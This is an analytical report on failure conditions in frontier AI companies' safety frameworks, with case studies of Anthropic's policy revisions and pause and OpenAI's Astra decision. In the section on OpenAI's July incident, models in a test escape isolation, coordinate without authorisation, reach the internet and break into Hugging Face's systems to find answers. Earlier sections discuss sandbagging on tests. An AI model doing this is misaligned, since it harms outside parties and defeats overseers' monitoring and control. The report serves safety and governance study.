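# Identifying conditions under which AI developers' safety commitments fail

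## What a safety framework promises and how it can fail

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for testing its most capable AI models and for acting when they become dangerous. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September that year. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A framework is a plan for models that do not exist yet, and by the time the company has to carry it out, its staff, its rivals and the law may not be what it had in mind. A failure condition is a circumstance, or a combination of circumstances, under which the framework would miss its goals. Researchers look for such conditions in advance, using methods largely from policy planning and safety engineering.

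### From threshold to decision

Most frameworks start from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. The company sets the threshold by asking how a model could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe and what abilities it would need to do so. Staff then test each new model for those abilities. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must put the matching safeguards in place, and named people decide whether those safeguards are good enough to continue training, using or selling the model.

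Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets one threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain classifier guards (software that screens for dangerous requests and answers), access controls for trusted users exempt from the screening, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and protection against theft. The company sets out its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their explicit approval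 only when its case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For instance, a model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then tighten its own security, guard against misuse before releasing the model, and guard against misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) before using it on a large scale inside the company. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Astra was the first model to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations,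 the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff set "alert thresholds" meant to be triggered before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. One such level is enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. For a model at that level, staff build safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google releases the model only if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google does not name the people who make up that function. The critique *Google DeepMind's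 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* faults the new governance section as thin and the whole arrangement as dependent on internal judgment.

Companies can also be more careful than their rules require. Anthropic's policy allows pauses that none of its specific commitments would trigger. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

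### What the law adds

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers then built on them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of Anthropic's policy, describes company frameworks as part of the basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The developer chooses its own thresholds but must describe how it defines and assesses them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the state lets companies design their own practices because they hold most of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar schemes. The EU's code of practice is slightly more specific about what a framework must contain. A company that signs it must sort each serious risk into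 measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. The company still sets the boundaries between tiers.

A developer can comply with the law through a different document from its best-known safety framework. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the Californian and European rules, and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

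### Four ways to fail

Complying with a safety framework is different from achieving its goal. The goal of OpenAI's framework is to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Compliance means doing what the document prescribes, such as running tests, writing reports and getting approvals. A company could publish a report two weeks late without hurting anyone, or meet every deadline and still release a model that helps someone start an epidemic. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its policy. It commits to hiring an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover substantive outcomes.

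In the simplest failure, a published rule applies and the company ignores it. Suppose OpenAI's tests put a model at the High level for cybersecurity, and managers short of time give it to every engineer in the company before anyone has built the safeguards against misalignment required for large-scale internal use. Outsiders might not find out about such a breach. At Anthropic, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously and can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company investigates and updates the board every quarter. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it can decide whether to tell the public.

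A company can also rewrite the rule. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a persuasion category, in which a model was rated Critical if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI said that the framework covers only severe harms of a specific kind and that persuasion does not meet its criteria, which include that the danger be measurable and that the harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with part of the problem, but not that this excuses OpenAI. A model that crossed the old persuasion threshold today would not trigger any requirement for persuasion under the current framework.

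A developer can have good reasons to rewrite its safety framework. In 2024 Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance because the best tests changed too fast for the board to pre-approve them, which seems a sound reason. Its May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that people making weapons were more likely to trick a public model than to steal one. The February 2026 rewrite, which ended Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals, simply because it could not reach it. That is a reasonable test for rewritten thresholds too, although outsiders can rarely see a developer's real motive.

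Harm can occur even when a company follows the rules in its safety framework. In 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The damage fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and OpenAI may have failed to meet the framework's requirement for security controls during development. But the framework requires safeguards against misuse only before a model goes to outside users, and safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal use. A test is arguably neither,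 so OpenAI could have met both of these requirements and the break-in would still have happened.

Finally, the rule may never trigger because testing missed the danger. A model might deliberately hold back in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If it scores as a novice in biology but performs as an expert once released, the company will have followed its rules in good faith and still sold a model that can advise on weapons, with only ordinary safeguards. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the abilities it studies, and its possible responses are to find a test method that defeats it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says its assessment could also be wrong because models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, notice more often that they are being tested, or change suddenly as they grow. Weak testing can also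 miss abilities that a model isn't hiding. Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its testers did. In METR's comparison, only seven of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to test for a model's full capabilities, though several companies have since revised their frameworks.

These categories overlap. Anthropic's rules allow it to publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect, so a company with the same rule could relax a safeguard on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and comply with its policy on both days. An observer might still reasonably call that a breach.

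Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company broke a rule or the rule was useless. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" certain risks, and Google must bring them to an acceptable level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, and so commit the company to little. When almost any safeguard can count as sufficient, a company will hardly ever be in breach, and it will appear to have kept its commitment even if a disaster occurs.

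A threshold can also fail to trigger because of how the company defined it, even when the measurements are right. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is for that automation to double the pace of progress. If the effective scale of models normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) at double the pace. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed this way if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It argues that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. Someone who thinks the automation is itself the danger would say the threshold fails to cover it.

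### Conditions inside and outside the company

An internal condition is a circumstance inside the company, such as how much of its models' activity it monitors, how many people review the alerts, or who may order a stop. An external condition is a circumstance outside the company, such as a rival's progress, the law, or an attacker's skill. The frameworks already include external conditions. When Google judges the risk that remains after its safeguards, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less protected, since its own release would then add less danger. Anthropic promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

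Many failures happen only when an internal and an external condition are present at once. For example, a company might rely on two safeguards against someone who wants several weeks of help with a biological weapon. A filter blocks dangerous requests, and staff review suspicious accounts and close them.

| | Attackers cannot get past the filter | Attackers can get past the filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff review alerts within a day** | Goal met | Goal met: staff close the account before the attacker gets far |
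| **Staff review alerts after a month** | Goal met: the filter blocks the requests | Goal missed: the attacker has had a month of help |

An analyst who assesses risks one at a time would rate the backlog as tolerable because the filter compensates for it, and the broken filter as tolerable because timely review does. The analyst would never consider the bottom right cell, where both problems occur together, because they always assume that everything else is working.

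The odds of the bad combination are also easy to underestimate. Suppose the filter is broken in one week out of ten, and the reviewers have a backlog in one week out of ten. If the two problems were unrelated, they would coincide in one week out of a hundred. But a trick for beating the filter that spread online would also leave the reviewers with more alerts than they could handle. If they had a backlog in six out of ten weeks when the filter was broken, the two problems would coincide in six weeks out of a hundred.

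OpenAI's framework contains one combination of this kind, though both parts are abilities of the model. A model that is strong at cyberattacks and can work for long stretches without direction might get past the company's isolation and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track any other risk. Finding all such combinations by hand is hard, because twenty conditions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and most of them are harmless.

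People in this field use three methods to look for failures, and the three are often confused. In scenario analysis, people describe several different futures and consider how the framework would fare in each. In a stress test, they choose deliberately severe conditions, such as a month's backlog combined with a broken filter, and check whether the plan still works. In red-teaming, they assign people or software to defeat a system, a safeguard or an argument. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a 2026 example, in which the company built an automated attacker to test its biological-weapons filters and compared the attacker's findings with those of outside bounty hunters.

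## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with that promise. The promise implied that if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause work on it until they were. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, but nine months later it delayed its next model anyway.

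### The promise before 2026

Anthropic's policy grouped the safeguards it required into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had described levels two and three in detail but had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined, because it did not yet know which safeguards more advanced models would need. It had therefore promised to wait for safeguards without knowing what they would cost.

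Over the next two years Anthropic left the promise in place but made the policy less specific, as the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records. In October 2024 it replaced fixed numbers for testing, such as spending 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities, with a general requirement to match the effort of a likely adversary. It also downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves and keep running on their own, so that reaching it would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. In March 2025 the company gave up a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. That is plausible, but the change also removed a deadline, so Anthropic no longer had to decide early how it would recognise a model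 that needed level four.

The promise changed what Anthropic built. To meet level three, the company developed classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the full set of safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic said it did this alone and at reasonable cost, but it did not expect to meet the higher levels that way. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

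### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It drops Anthropic's commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies do. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

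The two lists differ most on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor the developer's own staff, including the chief executive, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, assess its models' behaviour, improve its red-teaming and publish the findings. Because the plan commits to activities rather than to the result Anthropic recommends, Anthropic could complete all of them and still have a model that a foreign intelligence service can steal.

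Three new instruments support the plan: a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and external review. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals ambitious but not binding, and it grades its own progress. In October 2026, it marked its red-teaming goal as complete almost three months early. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify the risks. It must also acknowledge when the risk is significant in absolute terms, even if its own contribution looks small compared with that of rivals' models. Anthropic has to commission an external review only when a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release.

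An appendix keeps a conditional form of the old promise. Anthropic promises a delay that applies while it has a clear lead in automated research. It also promises one if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and this second delay lasts until Anthropic's own precautions are as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

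These commitments do not cover the most worrying situation. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within weeks of each other, and one of the competitors is careless. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. The same is true if Anthropic cannot find out how careful its competitors are.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, without restoring the promise:

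- Version 3.1, in April, added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the appendix does not cover.
- Version 3.2, also in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.
- Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in both directions. The threshold now covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, where it used to require far worse. But a model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist, where significant help to an expert team used to be enough.
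- Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report. It also reduced the guaranteed readership of the complete text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

The policy page of Anthropic, which the company last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4 as the latest.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic defended the rewrite by arguing that society should care about the combined risk from all AI developers, and that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In its view, if it paused, others would carry on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

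Looking at total risk makes sense for some dangers. If a rival already sells a model without safeguards that can help design a virus, Anthropic adds little danger by selling an equally capable model with safeguards. The reasoning is weaker for dangers that begin inside the company. A misaligned model that sabotages Anthropic's own research, or a thief who steals Anthropic's best model, adds a new risk however badly other companies behave.

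There is good evidence that competition discourages companies from stopping alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support international tools for slowing everyone at once. A proposal summarised by Fudan University likewise calls for laboratories in several countries to suspend work together, subject to verification, because a single laboratory would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. (Antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree among themselves.)

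Anthropic may still influence its rivals. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by describing a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy responsible practices because job candidates and customers reward them. If rivals copy easy precautions, they might also copy some more demanding ones, but Anthropic has never tested whether they would copy a long pause.

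The claim that the least careful developers would set the pace holds only if they are also the fastest. When Anthropic leads, a pause slows the frontier until the next company catches up, and the appendix on competitors accordingly promises a delay in that case. The benefit may be small, though. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei puts the usual gap between the leading US companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than 6–12 months. Unless others joined it, a lone pause could therefore slow the frontier by a few months at most.

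RogerDearnaley, a commenter on that post, gave a hypothetical in which things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone then looks worse than continuing. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67% (a third of 80 plus two thirds of 60).

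But this calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the others hurry. If it does, and this lowers everyone's chances by more than seven percentage points, Anthropic would do more good by stopping. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that its idea of the top is "woefully inadequate". Nobody has measured well how much Anthropic speeds up the others, and the argument against pausing alone depends heavily on it.

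The last step, that a company which pauses loses its ability to do safety research, assumes that pausing means withdrawing completely. A company that delays one training run keeps its existing models, customers and staff, and can even move people from building models to making them safe. The claim is more plausible for a pause of several years, because the company would have shrinking revenue and only outdated models to study.

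Together, these points support Anthropic's refusal to promise that it would pause indefinitely regardless of what other developers did. But it could still have made other firm promises, such as to pause for a fixed period or until a named rival released a comparable model.

Critics make the simpler objection that a promise is meant to bind a company when keeping it is hard, so a promise dropped at that point was never a constraint. The level-three safeguards are only a partial answer, because Anthropic says their cost was reasonable, and it withdrew the promise before reaching the levels it expected to be much harder. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old wording and defined levels four and five so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have betrayed the policy's spirit. GovAI agrees with Anthropic on this narrow point, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments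 that a company won't follow. Honesty is a good reason to tell the public about a retreat, but it does not establish that the retreat was necessary.

### The conditions that came together

Four conditions lay behind the rewrite, and Anthropic had seen most of them coming.

| Condition | Inside or outside the company | Had Anthropic foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals kept advancing without equivalent commitments | Outside | Yes. Earlier versions warned that it might revise key commitments in this case |
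| No law required every developer to have the same safeguards | Outside | In part. It expected to need governments' help at the higher levels and hoped to get it |
| The safeguards and thresholds were hard to specify | Inside | In part. It left the higher levels blank, but underestimated how ambiguous the thresholds would be |
| The company could amend its own policy | Inside | Yes. It had this power from the start |

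Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear event that would persuade other companies and governments to act. The main surprise was how ambiguous the evidence was. In biology, its models eventually passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it could not make a strong case for others to do the same with such ambiguous evidence.

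Each condition mattered because of the others. If the law had required the same safeguards of every developer, Anthropic would have lost little ground by waiting for them. If the higher safeguards had been well defined and affordable, it could have installed them without a long pause, as it did in 2025. If an outside body could have vetoed amendments, Anthropic would have had to keep the promise, break it openly or persuade that body to approve a change. Under version 3.0, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can advise against a change but not veto it.

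An analyst in 2023 could have predicted much of this from the policy and its known gaps. Anthropic had promised to wait for safeguards it had not defined, expected to need help that governments had not offered, and kept the power to change its mind if competitors did not follow. The analyst could not have known the date but could have listed warning signs, such as a rival with equally capable models and weaker rules, or a missed deadline for defining level four.

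### Competitor clauses in other frameworks

Other companies also let their rivals' behaviour affect their own safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Google and Anthropic can also consider rivals' models when they judge the risk from their own.

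Each clause is sensible by itself, since a company gains little by withholding what everyone can already get elsewhere. Together, though, the clauses could lower standards step by step. One company might release a poorly protected model, a second might relax its safeguards to slightly above that level, and a third might cite both to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's rule that it must remain more protective than the other developer would slow the decline, but a company can obey such a rule by being only slightly more protective than the least protective developer. All three could end up with weak safeguards without breaking a rule. GovAI had a related worry that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

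### A threshold and a delay in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, shortly before its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its automated-research threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because a company can expect the pace of its research to double before there is proof of this from any single model.

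Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards to continue training or deploying a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The old and new thresholds differ in their details, so the comparison is not exact, but nine months after withdrawing its promise, Anthropic announced something close to the event it had written the promise for. The current policy requires Anthropic to delay only in the two situations set out in the appendix.

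METR had already examined how close Anthropic was to the threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it. Readers cannot check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

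On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. None of the policy's specific commitments required the delay.

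The delay does not fit either side's argument well. Critics had reason to expect that Anthropic would not slow down without a binding promise, but it did. Anthropic had argued that a company which stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals, yet it chose to give up six weeks in a close race. Investors did not seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. They had been trading for less than two weeks, after an offering that raised $81 billion, which *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes as the largest on record. One morning's share price is little evidence of how customers would react or what a longer pause would do, but it is some evidence that a short pause need not be commercially ruinous.

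Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimate that the delay slowed the arrival of dangerous AI very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. The slowdown is much shorter than the six-week delay because Anthropic delayed one training run while its other research continued.

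Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. This delays the speedup that AI brings to AI research. The forecasters estimate that keeping to the wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants legislators to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the forecasters expect would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a far more dangerous kind,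 in which case the waits would total only twelve weeks.

However, the figure of two to three days is a poor measure of the pretraining delay's value, because Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment before training began. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The six weeks will have been worthwhile if these staff make the model much harder to steal, even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Even a longer delay would not have helped much if they achieve little.

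Outsiders will find it hard to tell which of these happened, or even whether the delay was real. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake after such a public statement. When companies temporarily changed pace on earlier occasions, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed predictable and verifiable slowdowns, not only "ad hoc decisions". Anthropic's delay was ad hoc in this sense, since no published test triggered it and none will end it. Amodei still calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. In 2023 the company had tied stopping to its models'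 abilities and the state of its safeguards, which outsiders could at least try to check.

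## OpenAI's response when its Astra model reached the highest risk level

None of Anthropic's specific rules required its November 2026 delay, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt development of any model at the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be at that level, and it released Astra 27 days later.

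In July, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI was still repairing its research environments at the time of the Astra finding, so some measures that look like compliance with the framework were responses to the break-in. The dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its other posts help to separate those measures from the ones taken under the framework.

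| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–19 July | During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models break into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an AI agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| After the incident | OpenAI pauses some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical level |
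| 18 August | OpenAI says that its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run, which is for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra has reached the Critical level |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

### The July incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Many copies of the models worked on the tasks at once, and each was supposed to work alone. Some copies that got stuck began sharing information without authorisation, gained internet access and searched other companies' systems for the answers. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data and the break-in did not raise the models' scores. Some copies saw what the others were doing and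 declined to join, writing in their reasoning that it was unethical.

OpenAI attributes this behaviour partly to training. An earlier training run had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the main model involved more likely to cheat in the test. The models also rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. There were 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the copies discussed with each other.

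A tendency to cheat does not explain how a test became a break-in at another company. OpenAI's account points to three further conditions:

- The models were very capable, and OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards.
- Their tools gave them a route to the internet that OpenAI had not intended.
- The monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on these tests.

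OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the gap in monitoring. The company had concentrated its monitoring on models its own staff used and on its most advanced training runs, because these could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Those criteria were sensible, but the July tests turned out to meet them too, because the isolation that should have kept the models off the internet failed.

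If any one of these conditions had been absent, the outcome would probably have been milder. Weaker models might not have found the flaws they needed. Without a route to the internet, the models could have damaged OpenAI's research systems but not Hugging Face's. With monitoring, staff could have intervened. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour after the incident, and the next incident may look different.

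Staff also missed an early warning. In late May, one team saw unauthorised messages and internet access. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages, and testing soon resumed.

The framework did little to prevent this combination, because its requirements for safeguards arguably did not cover tests. Its rule about halting development did not apply either, because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, High. The framework did matter afterwards, when OpenAI promised in its first public statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, to review the incident with the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

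Most of this account comes from OpenAI, but outside investigators checked part of it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how the models behaved and reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

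However, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The warning signs in May and the decisions about which runs to monitor came earlier. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own account of its management's role.

### What the framework required and what OpenAI did

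A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI is concerned that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

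OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at this level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Models that OpenAI forecasts will reach this level also require additional safeguards.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring all uses of Astra in which the model could act through tools. On 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing was running under the new rules, while a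 significant number of other jobs remained paused.

This was a partial pause, whereas the framework refers to a halt. OpenAI could defend it in two ways. First, on 7 August the company had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and it did not formally designate the model until 1 September. Second, the halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so it can end before engineers have applied them everywhere. Both defences fit the text. But if they are accepted, a company that delays the designation or drafts a standard quickly might never have to halt, although it would still need adequate safeguards during development.

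The framework's commitment to stop probably had little to do with OpenAI's two-week training pause. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* also reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference, earlier in the week of the Astra finding, that they were already slowing research to improve security. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause alongside the Astra finding and the commitment to stop, which could suggest a causal link. The reason for the pause is less clear because OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

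The clearest effects of the Astra finding were therefore the measures of 7 August and the stricter conditions for release, both of which were substantial. The rules OpenAI introduced after the July incident required it to monitor training and tests in which models used tools. After the finding, it also had to monitor every other use of Astra with tools, including everyday work by its own staff.

OpenAI did not meet the expectation, stated in its 2025 framework, that it would update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios reported on 18 August, eleven days after the Astra finding, that the company was still rewriting the framework. The 2025 version sets security and safeguard standards for the High level but leaves those for the Critical level for later. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI probably had a Critical model while it was still deciding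 what security and safeguards such a model needs.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI had to guard against two dangers: a malicious user could turn Astra against someone, or Astra could attack something without being asked.

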